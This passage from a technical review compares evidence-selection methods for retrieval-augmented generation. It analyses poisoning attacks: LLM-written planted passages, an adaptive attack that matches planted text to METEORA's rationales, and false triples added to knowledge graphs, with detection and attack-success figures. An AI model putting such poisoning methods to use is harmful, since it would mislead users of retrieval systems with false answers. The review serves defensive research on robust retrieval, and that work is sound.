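- π_θ is the probability that the model in training gives to a rationale, and π_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model.
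- The first logarithm inside the brackets measures how much training has raised the probability of the preferred rationale. The second does the same for the dispreferred one.
- β sets how much a given change counts. With a small β, the model has to move further from the original to reduce the loss.
- σ is the logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1.
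- E is the average over all pairs.

Before training, both ratios are 1, so the difference between their logs is 0, σ(0) = 0.5, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of r_w and halves that of r_l, the difference becomes log 4, σ(log 4) = 0.8, and the loss falls to 0.22.

During training, the model receives the correct passage along with the question. In use it receives only the question, so Saxena and colleagues rely on the skill carrying over. In their appendix, however, one rationale in each pair explains why a relevant passage is relevant, and the other is an attempt to justify an irrelevant passage. Such pairs would teach a model to recognise good passages, which isn't quite the same skill as writing good search instructions.

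The appendix also proves that, with enough data, training converges to the best possible policy. This result holds for DPO in general and assumes that the preferences already reflect which evidence is relevant. A corollary titled "Superiority over Re-ranking" lists advantages of the method but doesn't derive any gain in retrieval.

### From rationales to passages

METEORA then builds its selection in up to three steps:

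1. Pairing: for each rationale, take the passage with the highest cosine similarity to it. Two rationales may pick the same passage.
2. Pooling: average the vectors of all the rationales, rank every passage by its similarity to that average, and cut the list with the elbow rule from "How many passages should the system read?". If no drop is large enough, cut where the curve bends most.
3. Expansion (optional): add the passages immediately before and after each selected one, in case the splitting has cut a clause in two.

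Suppose rationales 1 and 2 lead to passage 17 of the contract, rationale 3 leads to passage 31, and the pooled list keeps 17 and 18. Expansion adds 16, 19, 30 and 32, for a total of seven passages.

On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, pairing alone found 67% of the relevant evidence with the shortest passages tested. Pooling raised this to 82%, and expansion raised it to 89%. The elbow controls only the pooled part of the selection. Pairing always includes the closest match to each rationale, however weak.

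A second language model, the verifier, checks the selected passages against the rationales and discards any it flags. The project's web page, *Ranking-free evidence selection for sensitive-domain RAG* (2026), lists three kinds of flag. A factual violation is a false statement, and a contradiction is a conflict with other passages the verifier has accepted. An instruction violation seems to mean that the passage doesn't fit the instructions METEORA derives from its rationales.

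In the bridge example, the contradiction flag can show that passages A and B give different years, but not which year is wrong. If the verifier accepted B first, it would flag A for conflicting with accepted evidence.

### How much better is the retrieval?

The experiments used six datasets in which people had marked the relevant evidence. METEORA chooses its own number of passages, so Saxena and colleagues gave every baseline the average number that METEORA had selected on that dataset. Recall was:

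| Dataset | Documents | Passages | Best baseline | METEORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract-NLI | Non-disclosure agreements | 3 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| PrivacyQA | Privacy policies | 6 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| QASPER | Research papers | 8 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| FinQA | Financial reports | 10 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| CUAD | Commercial contracts | 12 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| MAUD | Merger agreements | 33 | 0.51 | 0.72 |

METEORA averaged 0.93 across the datasets, compared with 0.82 for the best single baseline, a BGE reranker. The largest gain was on merger agreements, which average about 351,000 tokens. The FinQA documents average only 700 tokens and were chosen because they contain the answer, so there was much less to search, and ordinary similarity did slightly better than METEORA.

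Precision was 0.19 for both METEORA and the best baseline, so about four in five selected passages weren't relevant. On merger agreements, precision was 0.03, or roughly one relevant passage in 33.

The abstract's two main figures, 13% higher recall and 21% higher precision, come from different versions of the system. Without expansion, precision rises to 0.23 but recall falls to 0.89. That version also selects fewer passages, while the baselines it is compared with appear to return more, which lowers their precision.

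The claim of 80% less evidence is based on an average, across datasets, of how many times more passages a baseline needs to reach similar recall. Contract-NLI raises that average because the baselines needed all 64 passages there to match METEORA's three, a ratio of 21. On the other five datasets, the ratio for SBERT, a standard encoder, averages about 1.7, or roughly 40% less evidence.

DPO training added 0.05 to average recall. With an untrained model writing the rationales, recall was 0.88, already above every baseline. The text reports that DPO raised recall on merger agreements by 23.7%, but the table shows a rise from 0.65 to 0.72, or about 11%. None of the eight baselines rewrote or expanded the question. The results therefore show that a fuller description of the evidence retrieves better than the question alone, but not that rationales have any advantage over a well-expanded search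 query.

Passage length also matters. With shorter passages, METEORA's recall on merger agreements was 0.39, compared with 0.15 for the best baseline, while the two tied at 0.90 on QASPER.

The answers also improved, by 33% on average. GPT-4o graded samples of 100 answers per dataset, counting only questions for which every method had retrieved the correct evidence. The gain must therefore come from the other text in the prompt, or from the order and amount of text.

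METEORA was faster than the SBERT pipeline, taking 2.9 seconds per question compared with 4.0, but its generator also processed less text, about 12,000 tokens compared with about 37,000. If processing time is proportional to length, SBERT would start its answer after about one second when given as much text as METEORA, which took 2.4 seconds to start. METEORA would therefore save time only when the alternative is a much longer prompt.

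### How much planted text got through?

To test robustness, Saxena and colleagues planted text for 30% of the questions. A language model was given the question and the correct passage, and wrote a plausible wrong answer and about 100 words that might lead a reader to it. For a question about who can see the jobs that a user posts on Fiverr, a marketplace for freelancers, the model wrote a passage about encryption that included a promise that Fiverr will never sell or share users' content without explicit agreement.

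They then measured how well METEORA and a perplexity filter detected the planted passages. Precision here is the share of flagged passages that were really planted, and recall is the share of selected planted passages that the method flagged. The last column is 100% minus recall:

| Dataset | Perplexity filter, F1 | METEORA, F1 | METEORA, precision | METEORA, recall | Planted text that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
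| QASPER | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 54% |
| Contract-NLI | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 39% |
| FinQA | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 52% |
| PrivacyQA | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 52% |
| CUAD | 0.09 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 55% |
| MAUD | 0.06 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 66% |

On average, 53% of the planted passages that METEORA selected reached the generator. On merger agreements, where the rationales helped retrieval most, two in three did.

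The 4.4-fold improvement in robustness claimed in the abstract is relative to the perplexity filter. That filter is a weak baseline here, because a language model wrote the planted text in fluent prose, and Qian's experiments had already shown that fluent documents easily pass such filters. The comparison with no defence is even less informative, because a system with no detector flags nothing and therefore has an F1 of 0, whether or not the planted text affects any answers.

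METEORA's precision averaged 0.41, so about six in ten of the passages it flagged were genuine. These false alarms seem to have done little damage to retrieval, since the verifier lowered average recall only from 0.94 to 0.93 in the main test. Most of the selected passages were irrelevant anyway, and losing an irrelevant passage doesn't lower recall. In a collection where only one passage contains the answer, a false alarm could do much more damage.

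Saxena and colleagues write that METEORA "successfully defends against attacks and produces correct answers", but the table they cite contains only detection scores. Without an attack success rate, readers can't tell how many answers the undetected planted passages changed. They also don't report whether selecting evidence by rationale lets in fewer planted passages than selecting it by similarity to the question. They argue that specific rationales should make accidental matches with planted text less likely, but concede that the training used ordinary wrong evidence, not passages written to deceive.

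### What the flags mean

Instruction violations made up 87% of the detections, and Saxena and colleagues infer that attackers mainly try to change how the model works instead of changing facts. But their experiment determined what the attacks looked like. The prompt that generated the planted text asked for a wrong answer and a passage supporting it, and the printed example contains no instructions to a model.

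More likely, the label reflects the verifier's own criteria. Its instructions come from the rationales, which describe what to look for. A passage about encryption doesn't meet a request for information about who can see job posts, so the verifier could flag it without checking any facts. The same rule would flag an honest but irrelevant passage, which is consistent with the high rate of false alarms.

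The percentages in the breakdown by flag are probably shares of everything the verifier flagged, although the caption describes them as shares of the poisoned evidence. If the caption were right, they would add up to METEORA's recall. For merger agreements, however, instruction violations alone come to 46%, while recall was only 34%. On FinQA, the three kinds of flag add up to 39%, which matches the verifier's precision (0.39) and not its recall (0.48).

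### What an attacker who knows the method could do

The tests include no adaptive attack, in which the attacker designs the text with knowledge of the defence. Saxena and colleagues acknowledge that new kinds of attack may get past METEORA. One such attack looks fairly simple, because the code is public and the rationales depend only on the question. An attacker who expects a certain question can generate similar rationales and write a passage to fit one of them.

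Pairing makes this easier for an attacker because it selects the passage closest to each rationale. With four rationales, as in the project's sample code, the attacker has four chances to get a passage selected and needs only one to succeed. The verifier then applies the same rationales, so a passage that fits them should also be less likely to trigger the flag that accounts for most detections.

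For the bridge question, a natural rationale would be "look for a statement of the year when the bridge opened to traffic", which passages A, B and C all fit. A rationale to look for official records would favor the engineering survey, C, over an anonymous web page, but it would stop helping if the attacker added "according to the official survey" at the top of B.

### Can people use the instructions?

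Saxena and colleagues also asked four experienced annotators to review 100 examples. Each annotator saw a question, a passage, the flagging instruction and the verifier's flags, but not the correct label. They said whether the instructions would let them identify the passage as poisoned or problematic, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Their decisions matched the correct labels 86% of the time, and their average confidence was 3.64.

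The 86% is hard to interpret without a control group. Annotators who saw only the question and the passage might have done nearly as well, and someone who always answered no would have too if most of the passages were clean. The study suggests that people find the instructions understandable, but it tested the filtering step, not whether a reader can tell why METEORA selected a passage. Whether a stated reason is the real cause of an answer is a separate problem ("Can a reader tell which evidence produced the answer?").

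### Selectors that read the passages before giving reasons

METEORA's model writes its rationales before it sees any passages, so they can't include comparisons between passages. *Shifting from Ranking to Set Selection for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2025) presents SetR, in which a language model first reads the question and 20 candidate passages. It then lists the information required and picks passages to cover it, much as in OptiSet's selection stage. GPT-4o did this for 40,000 training questions, and a much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, learned to imitate it.

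Lee and colleagues also trained two variants, one that reasons in a general way ("let's think step by step") and one that outputs its selection with no reasoning at all. This is the comparison missing from the METEORA experiments. With the same retriever and generator throughout, exact match (or accuracy, for MultiHopRAG) was, in percent:

| Selection | Passages | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | MultiHopRAG |
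|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retriever alone | 5 | 30.1 | 31.2 | 7.4 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4o as reranker | 5 | 33.9 | 34.4 | 9.4 | 45.7 |
| SetR, no reasoning | 3.4 | 36.7 | 34.8 | 10.4 | 46.2 |
| SetR, general reasoning | 2.9 | 36.5 | 35.3 | 9.8 | 45.3 |
| SetR, listed requirements | 2.9 | 36.6 | 35.4 | 10.8 | 47.1 |

The version without reasoning beat the GPT-4o reranker on all four datasets. Listing the requirements added less than a point on three of them and nothing on HotpotQA. When BM25 supplied the candidates, the full version scored 6.6% on MuSiQue, compared with 8.0% without reasoning. Lee and colleagues conclude that set selection and reasoning each make a distinct contribution, but most of the improvement in answers came from learning to choose a set. The clearest effect of reasoning was a selection about half a passage shorter. The simpler version may also have benefited from reasoning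 indirectly, if GPT-4o reasoned before making the choices used to train it.

RCER, a system from October 2026, gives written reasoning a larger role. In the selection step that Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RCER*, describe, a language model first writes an analysis z of how the candidates fit together, for example that two passages refer to the same person under different names. It then picks the passages J. Both come from a single response, in that order:

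P(z, J | q, candidates) = P(z | q, candidates) × P(J | z, q, candidates)

This raised answer F1 by 3.4 points on two-hop questions and 8.6 points on four-hop questions, compared with choosing passages directly. The difference from SetR may be due to the larger, 27-billion-parameter model or to the kind of reasoning, since a list of requirements can be written without working out how passages connect.

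A third possibility is that the reasoning helps the generator more than it helps selection. RCER passes its analysis to the generator along with the chosen passages. When Zheng and colleagues kept the same passages but removed the step that uses the analysis to derive the answer, F1 fell by 4.2 points on MuSiQue and 8.5 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

Passing the analysis to the generator could mislead it if a candidate is false, because the analysis draws on all the candidates, including those that RCER then leaves out. If the analysis treated the 1937 date from page B as correct, the date could still reach the generator after B was dropped from the prompt. Zheng and colleagues used ordinary question sets, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

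*QUBO-Optimized Evidence Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering with Unconventional Solvers* (2026) leaves the final choice of evidence to an optimisation program instead of a language model. The program picks the subset that best covers a list of requirements. The resulting answers were about as good as those from SetR-style prompts with the same model, and the selections covered more of the requirements. The written requirements matter more with this method, because the program can only satisfy the ones it receives.

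Whether page B is selected could depend on how those requirements are worded. In *Beyond Relevance-Centric Retrieval* (2026), a model checks passages against a written list of yes-or-no questions, some about single documents and some about the set as a whole. The model is instructed to select the smallest set that meets every item on the list, and each passage must satisfy an item that no other selected passage covers. For the bridge question, that set could be B alone, unless the list also included an item on whether two independent sources agree on the year, as only A and C do in that collection.

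## Can a system select a chain of evidence and keep false links out?

Suppose someone asks who was mayor of Ostrel when the bridge opened. The system needs two facts, the year the bridge opened and the name of the mayor in that year. The passage about the mayor may never mention the bridge, so its similarity to the question can be low. The system also can't identify the right mayor until it has found the year.

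If the system takes the year from the planted page, B, it will look up who was mayor in 1937. The list of mayors it finds may be accurate, but the answer will still be wrong because one false link misdirects every step after it. A longer chain also has more links that could be wrong. If each of three links is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right only 73% of the time (0.9³).

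A reasoning chain is a sequence of facts or passages that leads from a question to an answer. Systems that select whole chains can find passages that top-k retrieval misses, but most choose each link by how well it fits rather than whether it is true.

### Following links between passages

An early system of this kind used Wikipedia's own hyperlinks. Asai, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Retrieve Reasoning Paths over Wikipedia Graph for Question Answering*, start from paragraphs that share words with the question and then move to paragraphs linked from them. A recurrent neural network, which keeps a running summary h_t of the paragraphs chosen so far, gives each candidate paragraph p a probability:

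P(p | h_t) = σ(w_p · h_t + b)

Here w_p is a vector computed from the question and the paragraph, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function. A chain's score is the product of its probabilities. At each step the system keeps only the few best partial chains, a method called beam search. From the second step on, the system can also choose to stop, so chains can differ in length. On HotpotQA the system beat the previous best result by more than 14 points.

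Asai and colleagues also trained their chain-reading model on examples in which they had replaced the paragraph containing the answer with one that didn't contain it. This teaches the model to recognise an incomplete chain, but not a complete chain with a false link.

Most collections don't have hyperlinks like Wikipedia's, so *PropRAG* (Wang, 2025) builds links from the text. A language model extracts short, self-contained statements, called propositions, from the collection in advance. Two propositions are linked if they mention the same entity. For each question, beam search builds paths of up to three propositions and scores each path by how similar its combined vector is to the question's vector.

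One MuSiQue question asks for the death date of the governor of the city whose basilica has the same patron saint as Mantua Cathedral. The proposition most similar to the question, with a score of 0.43, is that the cathedral's patron saint is Peter. The fifth most similar is about a governor of Vatican City who died in 1952. The link between them, that St. Peter's Basilica is in Vatican City, isn't among the top five. Beam search finds this link at the second step, giving a path score of 0.479, and completes the chain at the third step with a score of 0.599. The right path ranks first at every step, but only narrowly at the second, where a useless path about a man who died in Rome in 1998 scores 0.476.

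With the same generator throughout, the F1 of the answers, in percent, was:

| Dataset | Passages ranked separately | HippoRAG 2 | PropRAG, path length 1 | PropRAG, path length up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 45.7 | 48.6 | 51.4 | 52.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 61.5 | 71.0 | 73.6 | 74.8 |
| HotpotQA | 75.3 | 75.5 | 75.8 | 76.3 |

HippoRAG 2, an earlier graph-based system, stores facts as triples (subject, relation, object). PropRAG already had most of its lead over HippoRAG 2 with a path length of 1, and Wang credits its propositions, which keep details that triples lose. Longer paths added only about a point or less, and allowing four links made the results slightly worse.

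An extraction step that drops those details can also create a false link from an accurate document. In one of Wang's examples, a drug shrank tumors only in patients under 50 with a particular mutation. The triple (drug, reduced, tumor size) omits both conditions, which turns the finding into a claim about all patients.

The PropRAG experiments used ordinary collections without planted text. PropRAG scores paths by similarity alone, so a false proposition that placed St. Peter's Basilica in another city would connect to the same entities and might score just as well as the true one.

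### Updating a list of facts between searches

Another approach is to search several times and keep notes. KAIR, which Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Finding What Matters*, introduce, works in rounds:

1. The retriever fetches five passages for the current query.
2. A language model adds their main keywords and triples to an index, for example (Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1931).
3. The model judges whether it knows enough to answer. If not, it writes a new query, for up to four rounds in all.
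4. The model answers from all the retrieved passages and the final index.

With Qwen2.5-7B, KAIR had an average F1 of 47.8% over four multi-hop datasets, compared with 43.3% for DeepNote, the best competitor, and 32.3% for ordinary RAG. Search agents, covered in "Are models that run their own searches harder to mislead?", plan their searches more freely.

Without any index, KAIR's F1 fell nine points to 38.8%. When the index guided the searches but the model didn't see it while answering, F1 was 42.0%. So about three of the nine points came from better searches and six from better use of the passages. An index built only once, after all the searches, gave 36.3%, which is worse than no index.

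KAIR is robust to the order of the passages. When Wu, Liu and colleagues shuffled them five times, the standard deviation of F1 was 0.96 with the index and 1.77 without it. They didn't test KAIR on false passages, where the index could be a weakness. A false year added to the index in the first round, for example, would shape the later queries and appear again in the final prompt, where the index typically gets most of the model's attention. The method has no explicit step for removing a fact that later passages contradict.

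### How ReliableRAG rates each link

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, try to keep false links out by giving every triple a credibility score. The chain-building part follows *TRACE the Evidence* (2024), which also builds chains from triples but doesn't rate their credibility. ReliableRAG does the first two of these steps in advance:

1. Extract: a language model turns each sentence of a document into triples, using the document's title to identify the subject.
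2. Rate: a second model, the evaluator, considers whether the subject and object exist and whether the stated relation holds. It then gives the triple a score from 0 to 10. In the prompt's two examples, Einstein as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics gets 0, and Röntgen gets 10.
3. Shortlist: for each chain built so far, the system puts the chain in front of the question to form a query, and scores every unused triple by its reliability, R. It keeps the K highest.
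4. Extend or stop: a third model, the selector, receives a multiple-choice list. Option A is to stop because the chain already answers the question, and each of the other options adds one triple. The system follows the most probable options, so one chain can branch into several.
5. Prune: the system updates each chain's confidence, keeps the F most confident chains and returns to step 3, until every chain has stopped or reached the maximum length.

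The reliability score is a weighted average:

R = αΦ + (1 − α)η

Φ is the cosine similarity between the query and the triple, η is the triple's credibility, and α sets the balance between them. An α of 0.4 worked best on development questions. The printed formula doesn't rescale η, so one point of credibility would outweigh any realistic difference in similarity. The system presumably divides η by 10 first.

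The confidence ω of a chain is cumulative. If ρ is the probability that the selector gives to the chosen option, then:

ω_new = ω_old × ρ

A chain's confidence starts at 1 and is multiplied by the probability the selector assigns to each link. If the first link gets 0.8 and the second 0.7, the chain's confidence is 0.56.

Finally, the generator receives the five chains with the highest confidence. One variant presents them as plain triples. The other supplies the full text of the documents the triples came from, with the most frequently used documents first.

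For the question about the mayor, the first link is the year of the opening. With α = 0.5 and credibility on a scale from 0 to 1, the scores might be:

| Triple | Φ | η | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1931) | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| (Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1937), if the evaluator doubts it | 0.88 | 0.3 | 0.59 |
| (Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1937), if the evaluator believes it | 0.88 | 0.9 | 0.89 |

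The false triple ranks higher as soon as its credibility exceeds 0.82. The ranking therefore depends on the evaluator, a model prompted to judge credibility from its internal knowledge. It can recognise a mistake about Einstein, but it has no basis for choosing between two opening years for a minor bridge. It would probably rate them about equally, and when η is equal the formula ranks by similarity alone. The credibility score therefore helps least with facts the model doesn't know, which are the main reason for using retrieval.

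The credibility scores also have no direct role after the shortlist, so a false triple that reaches it is not marked down for a low score. As Jiang, Yang and colleagues describe it, the prompt gives the selector the triples without their scores, and a chain's confidence depends only on the selector's preferences.

### Results with true labels and with a model's judgement

The experiments used 1,000 questions from each of three multi-hop datasets. Each question came with 10 or 20 Wikipedia documents and a false document that a language model had written to support a wrong answer. On HotpotQA, with Llama3-8B as the generator, the false document reduced the exact match (EM) of plain RAG from 49.9% to 19.3%, barely above the 18.9% that the model scored with no documents.

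The methods that use credibility scores had these EM results, in percent, with the false document present:

| Method | "Ideal" setting | Credibility judged by a model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt that states each document's credibility | 48.4 | 38.5 |
| The same prompt, with low-rated documents removed | – | 38.6 |
| CrAM | 50.8 | 33.4 |
| ReliableRAG, triples | 53.4 | 40.3 |
| ReliableRAG, source documents | 55.1 | 32.3 |

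In the "ideal" column, every Wikipedia document has a credibility score of 10 and every false document has a score of 1, according to the appendix. These scores in effect identify the false document for the methods, and Jiang, Yang and colleagues describe the setting as an upper bound on performance.

With those labels, a system could delete the false document and get the 49.9% that plain RAG scores without false documents. ReliableRAG's triple variant scores only 3.5 points higher. Its lead is larger on the other datasets. On 2WikiMultiHopQA it scores 45.4%, against 23.5% for plain RAG without false documents, and on MuSiQue it scores 29.1% against 18.9%. These gains suggest that triples and chains help a small model combine facts, whether or not any are false.

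The second column is closer to real use. There, the triple variant scores 1.7 points higher on HotpotQA than the method that removes low-rated documents, a difference of 17 questions out of 1,000. Its lead is clearer on 2WikiMultiHopQA (29.9% against 23.4%) and MuSiQue (19.5% against 15.3%).

The variant with source documents had the best result in the first column and the worst in the second. It restores the full text behind each triple, so a single misjudged triple can bring the whole false document back into the prompt.

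### How much comes from chains, and how much from credibility?

Jiang, Yang and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time. The table gives the EM of the triple variant with Llama3-8B. The last row repeats the results with model-judged credibility for comparison.

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, true labels | 53.4 | 45.4 | 29.1 |
| No chains, only the best-scoring triples | 47.5 | 32.2 | 23.9 |
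| No triple evaluation | 37.8 | 30.1 | 17.2 |
| Complete, credibility judged by a model | 40.3 | 29.9 | 19.5 |

(The row without chains uses whichever number of triples worked best on each dataset.)

With true labels, credibility contributed 15.6 points on HotpotQA and chains contributed 5.9. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the two were closer, at 15.3 and 13.2.

Comparing the last two rows is more informative, though Jiang, Yang and colleagues don't do so. Compared with no evaluation, having a model judge credibility raised the result by 2.5 points on HotpotQA and 2.3 on MuSiQue, but lowered it by 0.2 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It is unclear from the description whether the version without evaluation still ranked triples by similarity. If it did, the credibility scores contributed very little under realistic conditions, and most of the improvement over plain RAG came from triples and chains.

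It isn't clear why triples and chains help against a false document. Breaking a persuasive article into a handful of short statements among many accurate ones may remove whatever made it persuasive. But triples alone don't seem to explain the whole benefit. When Jiang, Yang and colleagues applied the same reliability formula to whole documents, with true labels, EM on HotpotQA was 47.9%, about the same as for triples without chains.

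The scores' small contribution is consistent with the evaluator's results in the appendix, where its area under the curve (AUC) is 0.86 for documents but only 0.67 for triples. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen item from the honest group scores higher than one from the false group, so guessing would give 0.5. ReliableRAG is based on the idea that rating small pieces is better than rating whole documents, yet the evaluator was much worse at it. The AUC for triples somewhat understates the evaluator's accuracy, though, because false documents also contain true statements, and a high score for one of those counts as an error.

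A better evaluator would help. In a version without chains, EM on HotpotQA rose from 34.4% with the default evaluator, GLM-4-Flash, to 41.3% with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. This 6.9-point gain is four times ReliableRAG's lead over just removing low-rated documents, though Jiang, Yang and colleagues call the differences between evaluators relatively small.

The false documents may have made the test easier. In the printed example, the question is which cartoon character the University of Oregon could use after a handshake deal with Walt Disney. The false document says it was Mickey Mouse, not Donald Duck as people believe, so it contains the correct answer, Donald Duck. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CrAM*, had already suggested that such denials explain why a system sometimes scores higher with a false document than without one. With the source-document variant, EM on HotpotQA rose slightly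 as the number of false documents increased. Page B about the bridge would not help in this way, because it just gives the wrong year.

### Two of the compared methods

CrAM changes how much the generator attends to each document. Language models have many attention heads, components that weight the earlier text when the model produces the next word. Deng and colleagues look for the heads that contribute most to false answers, by reducing the weight that one head gives to a false document and measuring how far the probability of the wrong answer falls. In those heads, CrAM then multiplies the attention to every document by its rescaled credibility:

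s̄ = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

The original tests included single-fact questions from TriviaQA. One false document reduced Llama3-8B's exact match (EM) score from 64.3% to 36.8%. With true labels, a prompt that stated each document's credibility raised the score to 53.5%, while CrAM restored it to 64.4%.

The rescaling gives the lowest-rated document a weight of zero, however high its rating. That is ideal when the ratings are correct and one document is false. But if a model rates four accurate documents 8, 9, 9 and 10, the first gets no weight in those heads. On a multi-hop question, that document might contain a necessary link, which could be one reason CrAM did worse than the simple prompt on HotpotQA when a model did the rating.

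TruthfulRAG was built for a different problem. Liu, Shang and Zhang (2025), in *TruthfulRAG*, want the model to follow retrieved facts when its own knowledge is out of date. Their system extracts triples from the retrieved text, follows paths of up to two links, and measures how each path p changes the model's uncertainty:

ΔH_p = H(answer | question, p) − H(answer | question)

H is the entropy of the model's output, a measure of the model's uncertainty. The system keeps the paths that raise H by more than a set threshold, on the theory that a path that increases the model's uncertainty is probably correcting it.

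A false path can also make the model less certain, so the filter may keep false evidence. Doing so can raise the score on FaithEval, one of the test sets, which measures whether a model's answers follow its context even when the context contradicts the facts. GPT-4o-mini scored 4.6% on it without documents and 69.5% with TruthfulRAG. In a test like RAG-Stress, following false context would raise the misleading rate.

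TruthfulRAG nevertheless scored 38.1% on HotpotQA in the comparison by Jiang, Yang and colleagues. This was twice plain RAG's score and close to that of ReliableRAG with its evaluation step removed. TruthfulRAG uses no credibility scores, so the result is further evidence that breaking documents into facts and paths offers some protection by itself.

### False links planted in a graph

Some systems retrieve from an existing knowledge graph, a database of triples, instead of from text. The public can edit many of these graphs, including Wikidata. In *RAG Safety*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who can read the graph and add triples but can't delete any, and who knows the question but not the correct answer. The added triples use only entities and relations already in the graph, which makes them harder to notice.

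For each question, GPT-4 suggests five plausible wrong answers. A second model predicts the sequence of relations that a system would follow to answer the question. The attacker follows that sequence through the graph and attaches a wrong answer at the last step. In one example, the system must name the country where *Manchester by the Sea* was filmed, and a single added link from Manchester to England leads it to answer the United Kingdom.

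The attacker added at most 20 triples per question, to graphs that averaged about 4,200. On WebQSP, a set of 1,628 questions, the results in percent were:

| System | F1, clean | F1, attacked | EM, clean | EM, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 38.1 | 45.8 | 8.9 |
| GCR | 71.1 | 63.9 | 44.3 | 34.5 |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 50.2 | 51.3 | 27.5 |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 46.3 | 31.9 | 25.9 |

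Adding the same number of random triples did little harm; RoG's F1, for example, fell only to 67.4%. Zhao and colleagues overstate the attack's damage when they read the drop in RoG's EM as the corruption of 81% of its correct answers. Nearly half of the questions have several correct answers, and EM requires the complete set and nothing else, so one extra false answer is enough to fail. The share of questions for which RoG gave at least one correct answer fell from 85.9% to 75.6%. The attack is still serious, because the attacker's answer came first for 43% of questions.

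RoG and GCR both retrieve explicit paths, so paths alone can't explain why RoG did so much worse. Zhao and colleagues point to the final step, where RoG has a model specially trained on the graph write the answer. GCR uses a similar model only to propose candidates, and a general-purpose language model chooses among them. GCR ranked the attacker's answer first for 14% of questions. Retrieval let through at least one planted triple for over 90% of the attacked questions in RoG and SubgraphRAG, the two systems that Zhao and colleagues examined more closely.

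GraphRAG and similar systems build their own graph, using a language model to extract entities and relations from documents. This makes ordinary planted text less effective. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on MuSiQue questions, PoisonedRAG had an attack success rate (ASR) of 88.4% against conventional RAG and 57.6% against GraphRAG. The model that builds the graph may leave out a false claim that it reads alongside genuine text. Retrieval also favours entities with many connections, and a planted page typically introduces an entity with few.

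Liang and colleagues then designed an attack on links that many questions share. For example, how to detect the computer worm Stuxnet and how to mitigate it both depend on the technique it uses. A planted text that names the wrong technique can spoil both answers, and further planted statements about the wrong technique give it more connections. The ASR reached 98% in some tests, with less planted text than PoisonedRAG needed. Similarly, a false opening year for the bridge would affect questions about the mayor, the bridge's age and anything else that depends on the date.

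*KEPo* (2026) links otherwise unconnected false facts through invented accounts of how knowledge on a subject has changed. These accounts also raise the false facts' rank in retrieval.

An attacker can also break chains without stating anything false. The method in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) slightly rewords documents so that the system no longer recognises that two mentions refer to the same thing. If "Ostrel Bridge" and "the crossing at Ostrel" became separate entries in the graph, no path would lead from the bridge to its opening year. A credibility score for each triple wouldn't reveal this attack, because every triple could still be true.

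### Is a false link easier to find in a visible chain?

With an explicit chain, a reader can at least see which facts to check. A reader given only a mayor's name has little reason to doubt it. If the answer also includes the triple (Ostrel Bridge, opened in, 1937), the reader can run a second search for that fact, which would probably find passages A and C.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, the question asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a government position. Before the attack, RoG followed a path from Bachelet to Chile to Spanish. After the attack, it retrieved seven paths. One gave Bachelet's nationality as German, then correctly linked Germany to the German language. Others gave Chile's official language as Portuguese, French, German or Dutch. Anyone who knows a little about Chile would spot these errors, but RoG answered Italian,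 German, French and Spanish.

On an obscure subject, most readers would be no better than ReliableRAG's evaluator at spotting a false link. Triples can make this harder because they omit a claim's source and how cautiously the source stated it. The 1937 and 1931 triples have the same form, although one comes from an anonymous page and the other from an engineering survey. A system could attach the source to each link, but none of these studies tested whether that helps people find the false one more often.

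The chain a system shows may also not be the one that determined its answer. In the Bachelet case, the paths to French, Portuguese and Dutch had the same form, but the system included French and left out the other two. The section "Can a reader tell which evidence produced the answer?" discusses this problem further.

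## Are models that run their own searches harder to mislead?

A search agent is a language model that writes its own searches, reads the results and decides whether to search again or answer. KAIR, described in the previous section, does something similar but follows a set routine of up to four rounds. A search agent is freer to change the subject, check a doubtful fact or stop after one search. OpenAI Deep Research and Gemini Deep Research are commercial examples that run many searches to write one report.

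Salemi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *GrepSeek*, write the loop down formally. At step i, the model π receives the question q and the history so far, and it produces some reasoning t_i and an action a_i:

(t_i, a_i) ~ π( · | q, history)

The action is either a search or a final answer. Search results go into the history, and the loop continues until the agent answers or reaches a step limit.

An agent asked who was mayor when the Ostrel Bridge opened might get A, B and C from its first search. It could accept 1931 as the opening year and search for that year's mayor, or it could notice that B gives 1937 and search again to settle the date. In ordinary top-k retrieval, k fixes in advance how many passages the model reads. Each of an agent's searches may also return a fixed number of passages, but the agent controls the total by deciding when to stop searching.

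### Training on the final answer

Some agents run this loop from written instructions alone. Others learn it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many questions and training makes the steps of its better attempts more likely. Search-R1 (Jin et al., 2025) learned this way, with a reward that depends on whether the final answer is correct.

Salemi and colleagues trained their own agent, GrepSeek, on the same principle. The reward for an attempt τ is:

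R(τ) = φ(τ) × F1(answer, reference answer)

Here φ is 1 if the output has the required format and 0 otherwise. The agent makes five attempts at each question, and training scores each one against the rest:

A = (R − μ) / σ

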